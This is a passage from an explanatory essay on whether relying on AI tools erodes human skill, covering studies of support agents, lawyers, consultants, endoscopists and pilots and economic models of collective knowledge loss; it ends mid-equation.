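The tool is already dated. During the trial, which ended in February 2026, InFlow's standard chat model became Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. In October 2026, Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* cited current and former lawyers at Google and Meta who said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human-drafted ones. A junior has much less to do when an assistant writes the whole application well than when it rewrites selected sentences.

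### Customer support during software outages

Customer support agents learn whether they have done a good job much sooner than patent lawyers do. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) of 5,172 agents at one firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* cites figures from an earlier version of the study, which put the gain at 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled agents and found little effect on the most experienced.

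During the assistant's occasional outages, agents who had been using it kept part of their gain. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the firm's stronger ones, which suggests that they had picked up some of the experts' habits.

An outage has some advantages over a test. Agents can't prepare for it because they don't know it is coming. They keep doing their normal job for real customers, with the usual reasons to do it well, whereas some of the people in the hour-long experiments had little reason to try once the AI was gone. And a software fault is unlikely to happen just when a particular agent is doing unusually well.

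But agents also improve with experience, whether or not they have AI, so researchers need a good comparison group to measure how much of the gain from AI remains without it. Suppose that some agents resolve 2 issues an hour before they get the assistant, 2.3 with it and 2.15 during an outage several months later. They seem to have kept half of the gain. But if similar agents without AI went from 2 to 2.1 over the same months, AI raised the first group's speed by 0.2 issues an hour, and only a quarter of that, 0.05, remained during the outage. A firm that introduces a tool team by team provides a less reliable comparison group than random assignment would.

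Conditions during an outage may also be unusual. If the fault that stops the assistant also affects other software, agents will be slower for reasons unrelated to skill, and customers may bring different problems. Agents may put off a difficult case until the assistant is back, or reuse its earlier suggestions from memory. Remembering good phrases is a benefit, but we can't tell from a short outage whether agents would still remember them after a month without AI.

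The firm introduced this assistant, which used an early GPT model from OpenAI, in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send, change or ignore it. Newer systems can handle whole conversations. If a firm let them, its agents would see few examples to learn from. They might get only the customers the AI could not help, which are the hardest cases for a beginner.

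### Working beyond one's training

AI can also help people do work they never learned to do. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 573 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants attempted data science tasks outside their expertise, and some got access to ChatGPT and training in how to use it. The researchers chose tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself, so copying its answers would not be enough.

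Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. When everyone later answered technical questions without AI, Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used ChatGPT knew more. They compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

The consultants never had the skill, so they couldn't have lost it. The trial's technical questions measured explicit knowledge, not whether the consultants could repeat the tasks by themselves. Someone who can't explain a statistical method might still have a better idea than before of how to begin an analysis. The consultants also did only a few tasks. A consultant who worked on data science every day for a year would have many more chances to learn, and a stronger reason to.

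A newer trial, *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026), gave a random selection of 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools access to AI. Some tasks came from the apprentices' curriculum and others deliberately went beyond it. AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on the tasks beyond the curriculum. The gains were generally larger among apprentices with above-median knowledge of AI.

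The apprentices who used AI did more advanced work and understood the tasks no less well immediately afterwards. This is more encouraging than the result for the computer science students who used a coding agent and then knew less about their own code. But an apprentice who understands a task just after finishing it may still be unable to do the next one alone, and the trial does not show whether apprentices will be better technicians after a year of using AI.

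In another recent trial, law students who used AI early, to pull together legal sources on an unfamiliar subject, did better at later work without AI than a comparison group. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, discusses the trial in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast episode from the American Arbitration Association. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also had AI, but only to edit its work at the end. The trial therefore shows more about when to use AI than about whether to use it.

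The law students may have gained for the same reason as the Argentine participants in the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, who could repeat the AI's diagnosis of a business when asked about it again. A student who starts with a good summary of the law is better prepared for any later task on the same subject. To find out whether the students had become better at legal research, the researchers would have to test them on a new subject without AI.

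### Why might some workers keep more than others?

The support agents kept part of their gain, the senior lawyers did better without AI, and neither the junior lawyers nor the consultants showed an average gain. These groups differed in at least three ways that could affect learning.

| Workers | Feedback on their work | Did the tool display expert practice? | What they already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
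| Support agents | The customer's reply, usually within minutes | Yes, its developers used data on which agents did best | Little, for new agents |
| Patent lawyers | Often slow, unless a colleague checks the draft | Partly, through suggested wording and criticism | Some law for juniors, much more for seniors |
| Consultants | Partial, since code can run and still give a wrong analysis | Partly, through ChatGPT's general answers | Little data science |

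Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains why support agents kept some of their gains while the Turkish students who could copy solutions from the open chatbot did worse in exams. An agent who adapts a suggestion sees how the customer reacts and can use that in the next conversation. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition are consistent with this explanation, because agents often see similar problems and soon learn whether an answer worked.

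The assistant's suggestions also reflected how the firm's best people handled similar problems. A new agent normally sees few of an expert's conversations, so the suggestions exposed new agents to some of the experts' tacit knowledge. A consultant who asks ChatGPT for code also gets a usable example, but may not know enough to see why an expert would have chosen that method.

Prior knowledge might explain the difference between junior and senior lawyers. A senior who reads a suggested claim can often tell that it is too narrow, and learns something by working out why, whereas a junior may not notice the problem. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and skill, also concludes that experience shapes how much people gain. But experience does not always protect people from bad advice. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers. Those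 with AI did better on 18 tasks within its abilities, but were less likely than those without it to solve a problem that the researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly.

Research on teaching makes the lawyers' result more puzzling. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, while advanced learners often do better without the examples. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2003) call this the *expertise reversal effect*. If AI drafts worked like textbook examples, the juniors should have gained more than the seniors. Perhaps they didn't because textbook examples are reliably correct and students have time to study them, whereas junior lawyers have to judge whether the AI's wording is good and then move on to the next job.

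These cases all fit the hypothesis that people learn from AI's suggestions when they can tell good ones from bad. New support agents could do this because customers replied quickly, and senior lawyers could because they already knew a great deal. The consultants knew little about data science, and the feedback they got was incomplete. Some of the juniors may have received useful criticism from colleagues while others received none, which would also explain why their scores spread out.

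No study has randomly assigned these features, so this remains a guess. The differences could also come from how each study measured skill. The support agents went on doing the work they had practised, the lawyers did a related task, and the consultants answered questions about a subject they had just encountered. People usually do best on tests that resemble their practice, so the agents might have seemed less skilled on a written exam. The agents also had longer to learn than the consultants.

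A law firm could test the feedback hypothesis by giving juniors the same AI assistant and randomly choosing half of them to get a partner's comments on each draft the same day. If the hypothesis is right, those juniors should improve more than the others at drafting and redlining without AI. Partners would have to spend time on the comments, and the firm would also need a third group that drafted without AI and got the same comments, because feedback helps people learn whether or not they use AI.

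## Do experts lose skills they already have?

The senior patent lawyers who reviewed drafts better after three months with AI had evidently kept their skills, but the third premise of the claim predicts deskilling for experts in general. A deskilled expert usually keeps some of the skill and may need only a refresher, whereas someone who never learned it (never-skilling) needs the whole training. The most useful evidence comes from doctors who search the bowel for growths and from airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades.

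### Four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some of these are *adenomas*, which can become cancerous, and the doctor can usually remove them on the spot. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools now mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

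In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the equipment automatically switched the tool on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27 years' experience. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies these doctors did in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 they did without it in the three months after.

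The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, so the doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand (95 per cent interval, 16 to 105). They found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, averaging 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are rare, so a modest change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

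### What else changed?

The patients' age and sex explain little of the fall. The median age dropped from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones. But even if the share of patients aged 60 or over had fallen by ten percentage points, the detection rate would have dropped by only about two points. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, which would have raised the rate. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

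Less visible differences between the patients are harder to rule out. The clinics' records lack a reason for more than a third of the colonoscopies. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less urgent, with less to find.

The number of diagnostic procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. That record would have helped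 to test Osmani's explanation.

Doctors might also have saved difficult or easy patients for the days with AI. The automatic switch makes this unlikely, although Zhou thinks the paper doesn't make clear whether every case was assigned at random.

The detection rate on days with AI was puzzlingly low, at 25.3 per cent. Based on the earlier trials, the tool should have raised it from 28 per cent to about 36 if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even with AI, or the tool did little in these clinics. But a new mix of patients with fewer adenomas would also lower the rate, both with and without AI. The researchers would have needed data from similar clinics that had no AI in the same months to separate these explanations.

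Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that using AI made doctors worse at working without it. If this also happens in a trial, the group without AI does worse than it otherwise would, and the tool looks better than it is. In Poland, AI seemed to add three points when compared with unaided work in the same months, but the rate with AI was three points lower than before the tool arrived. Zhou replies that this explains the trial results only if the doctors in the comparison groups had also been using AI.

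The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The clinic with the highest initial rate also had the largest fall. Part of this may be *regression to the mean*, where a group that scores unusually high partly through luck tends to score lower next time, even if nothing else changes.

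### Lost skill or changed habits?

Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The number of procedures supports this doubt. The doctors did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18 per cent fewer than in the first. That count excludes the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the tool arrived. The doctors had hardly stopped practising, so if the fall was real, forgetting is an unlikely cause.

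More plausibly, they changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which people's eyes travelled less far over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. Someone used to waiting for the marks may keep waiting when none will appear. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who had just lost their AI helper also skipped more fraction problems, although they had known how to do fractions for years.

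In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors had shifted their attention to other tasks. With AI detecting growths, a doctor might concentrate on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or on deciding which growths matter. If that could be a good use of attention while the AI is running, it would improve results on those tasks, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure them.

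In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials to test whether the effect is real. They also say the fall happened once AI was withdrawn, but the clinics kept using it on other days, and a later trial suggests that this may matter.

### What happened in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma, so the detection rates in the two countries are not directly comparable.

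| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before. Three improved and three got worse. If we allow for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. This makes a large lasting loss unlikely, but not a moderate one.

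The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. Their rate also looks higher in the last phase than in the first, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three doctors who initially found fewer growths did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. There is therefore no clear sign that the less experienced doctors lost or gained skill. But the last phase came about 17 months after the first, and new doctors might have improved in that time anyway. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether AI slowed their learning.

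Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it. This fits a changed habit better than a lost skill. But there are other possible explanations for the different results. The experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI, since it did not help them find more growths and some doctors disliked its alerts. The trial also did not count growths under five millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the additional growths they missed may mostly have been ones the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

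A longer Japanese study also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Half of the rooms had AI, and the 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the centre introduced the tool kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

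But the patients examined in rooms with AI may have differed from those in rooms without it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and suggested that the tool distracts them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that unmeasured differences between patients are a likelier cause. If so, those differences could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

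Reviewers still had little evidence to work with in late 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites both that study and a trial that found no change in skill, and calls the evidence inconsistent.

### What airline pilots forget

Modern airliners fly on autopilot for most of a journey, so pilots get much less practice at flying by hand than the Polish doctors got at working without AI. To test how this affects pilots' skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed the automation in stages (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014).

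The researchers turned off the automation in stages, according to Inside Science. First they turned off the autopilot, so pilots moved the controls themselves but still followed the computer's instructions. Then they turned off the *flight director*, which gives those instructions, and pilots had to work out where to steer from their instruments. Finally they turned everything off, so the crew had to remember where the aircraft was and where it should go next.

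The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. "That's flat-out intellectual work," Casner told Inside Science. The finding is directly relevant to AI because office workers mostly use it for mental tasks and have few physical skills to fall back on.

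Physical skill can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) measured how closely airline pilots followed the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway when flying the approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, strayed further from the beams. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

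The two results are easier to reconcile given what the researchers counted. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Casner's team recorded errors in speed, altitude or course large enough to matter in operation. A pilot can drift further from the ideal line than before without making an error of that size, so control may become less precise long before it becomes unsafe.

Neither study had measured the same pilots years earlier. Casner's pilots may have learned to navigate without a map and then forgotten how, or they may never have learned it very well. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in more than how many landings they make. These studies show that some skills are weak in people who rarely use them, as we would expect from deskilling, but they don't show that those skills declined.

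### How fast do unused skills fade?

Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined the results of many experiments in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and tried it again later. The loss in performance grew from about 0.1 standard deviations within a day to 1.4 after more than a year. At that point, the average person would do worse than about 92 per cent of people did before the break. Mental skills faded more than physical ones, and accuracy faded more than speed, which agrees with what Casner found.

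These figures probably overstate what would happen to an established expert. Many participants had only just learned the task, and then stopped doing it completely. A radiologist who has read scans for 20 years and still reads some of them alone is much less likely to lose the skill. But experts who work every day can still lose a skill if AI takes over the part of the job that uses it. Similarly, the 747 pilots flew regularly but seldom without a map.

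Relearning is usually quicker than learning the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and timing how long he took to relearn them. After a day he needed about a third less time than at first, and after a month about a fifth less. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork (1992) explain this by distinguishing how well someone has learned something from how easily they can recall it. In their account, disuse makes a memory harder to recall, but much of the learning remains.

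Nonsense syllables are about the least memorable material there is, so an expert returning to meaningful work might save far more relearning time than Ebbinghaus did. But relearning quickly helps only people who have time to do it. A lawyer whose AI tool fails can take a week to get back into practice, whereas a pilot whose instruments fail has to cope immediately.

Even if people lose skills, relying on AI may do little damage to basic abilities such as attention and short-term memory. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point to years of research on "brain training", which has shown that practice barely improves these abilities in general. They suspect that handing work to AI will not weaken them much either, which would leave people able to relearn lost skills. They add that nobody knows whether the same holds for young children, or after decades of relying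 on AI.

### Does refresher practice work?

The obvious remedy is for experts to do some of the work unaided. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying so that they land more often.

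Practising flying by hand is not enough if pilots' thinking skills fade first. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but still follows the flight director's steering cues practises moving the controls, but not working out where to go. Similarly, the developers who retyped AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it. A good refresher has to remove whatever help has replaced the thinking.

The best tests of refresher practice come from jobs where people rarely use a skill but must have it ready. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) every month, or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed CPR excellently, compared with 26, 21 and 15 per cent in the other three groups. However, only 26 people completed the monthly programme, against 46 to 48 in each of the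 other groups, so those who stayed may have been unusually keen. Unlike legal judgement, CPR is also a short routine with a clear standard, which people can practise on a dummy in two minutes a month.

For AI, refreshers are still mostly a proposal. Two of the letters about the Polish study, including the one by van de Sande and colleagues, recommend regular sessions with the tool turned off. But the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their procedures without AI, and those were the procedures in which their detection rate fell. If they had got used to waiting for the tool's marks, more days without AI might not help unless something also made them search properly. For example, doctors could inspect each stretch of bowel before the tool shows its marks. Cash and colleagues list as open questions how valuable refreshers are and how often people would need them.

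Experts may not notice that their skills have declined. In one simulator test, airline pilots rated their manual flying more highly than their performance justified. A hospital could instead track each doctor's unaided detection rate, but it would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from a single doctor before AI and another 800 afterwards to have a good chance of spotting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the first three months.

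## How could individual losses become a collective one?

The fifth premise of the claim is that individual losses of skill add up to a collective one. But a profession can withstand many individual losses if a few specialists keep the skill, because they can take the hardest cases and retrain colleagues who have lost it. The premise is hard to test by experiment, because researchers would have to follow whole professions for a generation. Economists have instead built mathematical models of what would happen if people learned in certain ways.

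In these models, one person's loss can affect others in two main ways. Novices later become teachers, so a poorly trained generation may train the next one poorly. People who solve their own problems also leave behind knowledge that others use, and if they stop, everyone has less to draw on.

### Fewer places beside the best experts

Ide's model, in its June 2026 version, follows people through two stages of life, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs a project made up of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of these, and novices do the rest, so each expert who runs a project takes on N − I novices. The project produces:

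output = q · m^I · h^(N−I)

Here q is the expert's skill, m is a machine's productivity at a task and h is a novice's. Machines are more productive than novices at the tasks machines can do. Novices pick up the expert's tacit knowledge by working on the project, and start the next period with the same skill as the expert.

The economy grows because the best experts each train several people, while the weakest cannot afford to hire anyone. If every expert with a project trains four novices, an outstanding expert's methods reach 4 people in the first generation, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. If each trains only two, the methods reach 2, 4 and 8 people. In the long run, output is multiplied each generation by (N − I)^θ, where N − I is the number of novices each expert trains and θ is larger if the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

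Novices accept lower wages to work for better experts, because the skills they learn will earn them money later. Some would pay for a place, but they start with no money and can't borrow any. A lender can't check what tacit knowledge a novice has acquired, or repossess it if the novice doesn't repay the loan. So wages can't fall below zero, and the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide notes that McKinsey accepts only 0.6 per cent of applicants, although elite firms also turn people away to select for talent.

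When machines can do more of the tasks, strong experts replace novices with machines, even if the novices would work for nothing. The novices may lose more future income than the experts gain, but they can't pay the experts to keep them, so the experts have no reason to take that loss into account.

Suppose ten experts of skill 2 each train four novices, and these 40 are all the novices in the profession. Experts of skill 1 have no novices, so they produce nothing. Automation then halves the number of novices each project needs. The strong experts keep 20, and the other 20 go to ten experts of skill 1, who can now find staff. Every novice still has a job and a mentor, but the next generation has an average skill of 1.5 instead of 2.

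Output still rises immediately. If each project's output equals the expert's skill, and machines do exactly as well as the novices they replace, the profession's total output goes from 20 to 30.

However, experts who need fewer novices for each project may have time for more projects. If each strong expert can run two, they need all 40 novices again, and the next generation averages 2. How many projects they can run depends on what takes up their time. Suppose overseeing a novice's task takes an hour and overseeing a machine's takes 15 minutes. A project that used to take a strong expert four hours now takes two and a half, so the expert can run 1.6 projects in the same time and train 3.2 novices.

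| | Novices with strong experts | Novices with weaker experts | Output now | Average skill of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| After, with one project per expert | 20 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| After, with 1.6 projects per strong expert | 32 | 8 | 36 | 1.8 |
| After, with two projects per strong expert | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2 |

In this example, the strong experts would get back to four novices each only if the machines needed no supervision. Ide concludes more generally that if supervision times add up, automation leaves fewer novices with the best experts. Those experts would train more novices than before only if automating a task saved them more time than the task used to take.

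In this example the damage lasts for only one generation. The 20 novices who learned from strong experts become strong experts themselves, and since each can train two novices, together they can train everyone. In Ide's model the slowdown is permanent, because there is always someone even better whose methods have not yet spread. This holds only if skill has no upper limit and outstanding experts are not too rare. If they are too rare, long-run growth falls to zero with or without automation. The model is therefore a better fit for a field that keeps improving than for one in which all competent people are about equally good.

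Ide illustrates the permanent slowdown with numbers that are not estimates of any real economy. Each expert goes from 1.7 novices to 1.2, and machines are twice as productive as novices. After t periods, output with the new automation divided by output without it is:

1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^t

The 1.41 is the gain from more productive machines, and the 1.19 is the gain from weaker experts who start producing. The 0.84 reflects the slower spread of the best methods, and its effect compounds each period. Output is 68 per cent higher at first, 19 per cent higher after two periods and slightly lower after three. If a period is ten years, as Ide's discounting suggests, annual growth falls from about 2.7 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

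Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much weight people give to the future. At Ide's discount rate of about 4 per cent a year, a rough calculation suggests that the total income of current and future generations falls by about a sixth, before counting the cost of the extra machines. At a high enough rate, the early gains would outweigh the later losses.

Not all technology moves novices to weaker mentors. Ide also considers new work that only people can do. Such work leads the best experts to hire more novices and speeds up growth. Automating tasks that novices learn nothing from does not harm training. An expert with two novices may also teach each one better than an expert with four, which would offset some of the loss in the example.

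There is some evidence that early placements matter, but none yet that AI is moving novices to weaker mentors. Ide cites Paul Oyer (2006), who found that economists entering a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. Jaime Arellano-Bover (2024) found that young people in Spain earned more for years if their first employer was larger, apparently in part because they learned more there.

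### When does it still pay to train a novice?

Experts in Ide's model always teach the people they hire. Garicano and Rayo ask when hiring a novice is still worthwhile if AI can do the work that novices used to do in exchange for training. They prove that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than about 2.72 times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

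The threshold is Euler's number, e, and a simplified version of their earlier model of apprenticeship shows why. The junior can't pay for training, so the expert keeps everything the junior produces until it ends. But the junior can leave at any time and earn a living from what he or she already knows, so the expert teaches gradually, always leaving enough to learn to make staying worthwhile. If people discount future income at 10 per cent a year, the junior will stay as long as his or her productivity grows by 10 per cent a year until the training ends.

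The expert wants many years of the junior's labour, but a longer training period has to start from a lower level of productivity. If a trained person produces X a year, r is the discount rate and training lasts T years, the junior's work during training is worth this much to the expert today:

T · X · e^(−rT)

This is greatest when T = 1/r, or ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The junior then starts at X/e, about 37 per cent of a trained person's output.

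AI that performs below this starting level doesn't affect the plan. If AI performs above it, the junior has to start at a higher level to be useful, so the expert has less knowledge left to sell and the training is shorter. Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year, and a novice who barely outperforms AI produces $200,000. The trained lawyer produces 1.5 times as much as the novice, and a junior whose output grows by 10 per cent a year closes that gap in about four years instead of ten. If AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $600,000, the ratio becomes 3, and ten years of training is again the most profitable plan.

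Juniors who do more valuable work can still be less attractive to a firm. In Kellogg Insight's account of the model, associates at a law firm that uses AI start with more advanced work and bill more for it. But they also finish training sooner, so the partners have fewer years to recover the cost of training them.

If the ratio is below e, training is no longer guaranteed under the model to be as profitable as before, though it won't necessarily stop. The ratio is also hard to measure. Garicano and Rayo defined it slightly differently in an earlier version, comparing the trained person with AI working alone. A firm could estimate AI's output today, but it would need to know what AI will be able to do by the time a new recruit finishes training.

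The loss becomes collective if many firms make the same decision at about the same time, which is plausible because they can all buy the same AI. Silicon Continent points out that AI also makes Becker's problem worse, because juniors do less valuable work before a rival can hire them away.

### Skills that another firm will use

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes how firms can train too few people even when novices don't need to pay for a training place. In the model, people learn by doing tasks and become managers once they have learned enough. Managers use their skill and AI to create new tasks. Cheaper AI therefore takes existing tasks away from juniors but also helps managers create new ones.

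When a firm automates a task, people in its industry learn slightly less. The firm ignores this loss because one firm is too small to change the supply of managers, and because the people who would have learned from the task might have gone on to work for another firm. A single junior can't change the firm's decision by offering to work for less.

If people can learn a lot at work, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, junior wages are low, so firms leave many tasks to people. Juniors learn quickly and become managers who create more tasks for the next juniors. In the other, junior wages are higher, so firms automate more and people learn less. Cheaper AI improves the first state and worsens the second. At the extreme, firms automate all junior work and nobody learns on the job. The researchers call this a human-capital trap.

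Firms make about the same profit in both states, so they have little reason to try to leave the worse one. Workers bear almost all of the loss. But the two states exist only if people learn enough from their tasks. Otherwise, there is only one possible outcome, and the price of AI determines how much firms automate.

### Advice that makes learning less worthwhile

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model without mentors or firms. The model distinguishes general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge of one's own situation. For example, an investor needs to understand how stocks differ from treasury bonds and how much risk he or she can tolerate (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026). The model treats knowledge of one's own situation as useless without general knowledge.

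When people work to solve their own problems, they often also learn things that are useful to others. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault repairs a system and may also post an explanation online. The programmer investigates mainly to make the repair, and strangers get most of the benefit from the explanation. If an AI agent repairs the fault, the programmer has less reason to investigate and may never write the explanation.

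In the model, people put effort into learning until a little more would cost them more than it is worth. The reward for a little more effort is roughly:

value of a good decision × chance that general knowledge is accurate enough × how much the effort improves knowledge of one's own situation

Better AI advice reduces the last factor, because people already know more about their own situation. A decline in general knowledge reduces the middle one. General knowledge then changes from one period to the next like this:

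1/X_next = 1/(X + K) + D

X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by its precision. K is what everyone's learning adds to it, and D is how much the world changes in the meantime, which makes some old knowledge out of date.

Suppose X is 5, K is 5 and D is 0.1. Then X stays at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If people start relying on AI advice and K falls to 2, X drops to about 4.1 in the next period. If K stayed at 2, X would eventually settle at about 3.6. But as general knowledge declines, people have less reason to learn, so K falls further.

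The size of the collective loss depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning becomes less rewarding. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. If the elasticity is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a self-reinforcing decline can eliminate all general knowledge only if the elasticity is above 4.

The threshold of 4 comes from how people respond when very little general knowledge remains. If the stock of knowledge halves, people need only a quarter as much effort to keep it at the new level. With an elasticity of 4, they cut their effort to exactly a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock shrinks again. With an elasticity of 2, they only halve it, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers.

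Above 4, there is a tipping point in the starting stock of general knowledge. A society keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts above that point and loses all of it otherwise. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock is large enough to prevent total loss. Below 4, there is no tipping point, but more accurate advice still reduces the stock.

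This can happen even though everyone uses AI sensibly and makes better decisions at first. People's long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to some level, which may be zero, and then falls. That best level can be close to the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. For communities that are very good at pooling what they learn, it is more than 80 per cent of that accuracy according to the formulas, whenever collapse is possible.

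### How likely is a knowledge collapse?

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, notes that nobody has measured the elasticity. A value of 4 would be high for paid work, where most estimates of how hours respond to wages are below 1. But it may be easier to skip learning than work. The Chinese students who started using AI spent about 30 per cent less time on each assignment, though this doesn't reveal their elasticity because nobody knows how much the reward for learning had changed.

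Institutions can also limit how much people reduce their effort as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of medicine, where doctors need a minimum number of years of training however good their AI tools are. A profession with strict entry requirements is therefore less likely to collapse in the way they describe.

Some general knowledge also lasts much longer than the example suggests. The stock declines only because the world changes, and human anatomy hardly changes. If D were 0.001 instead of 0.1 and everyone stopped contributing, the stock would fall from 5 to only about 4.98 in one period. The danger is greater in a field like software, where an explanation of last year's system may have little use.

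In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model divides people into identical generations that never overlap. In reality, older people who learned without AI work alongside the young, and some people enjoy learning whatever the reward. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the model's stability results.

The model's own equations support part of this objection. Acemoglu and colleagues consider what happens if AI produces a constant amount of new general knowledge, S, without human effort:

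1/X_next = 1/(X + K + S) + D

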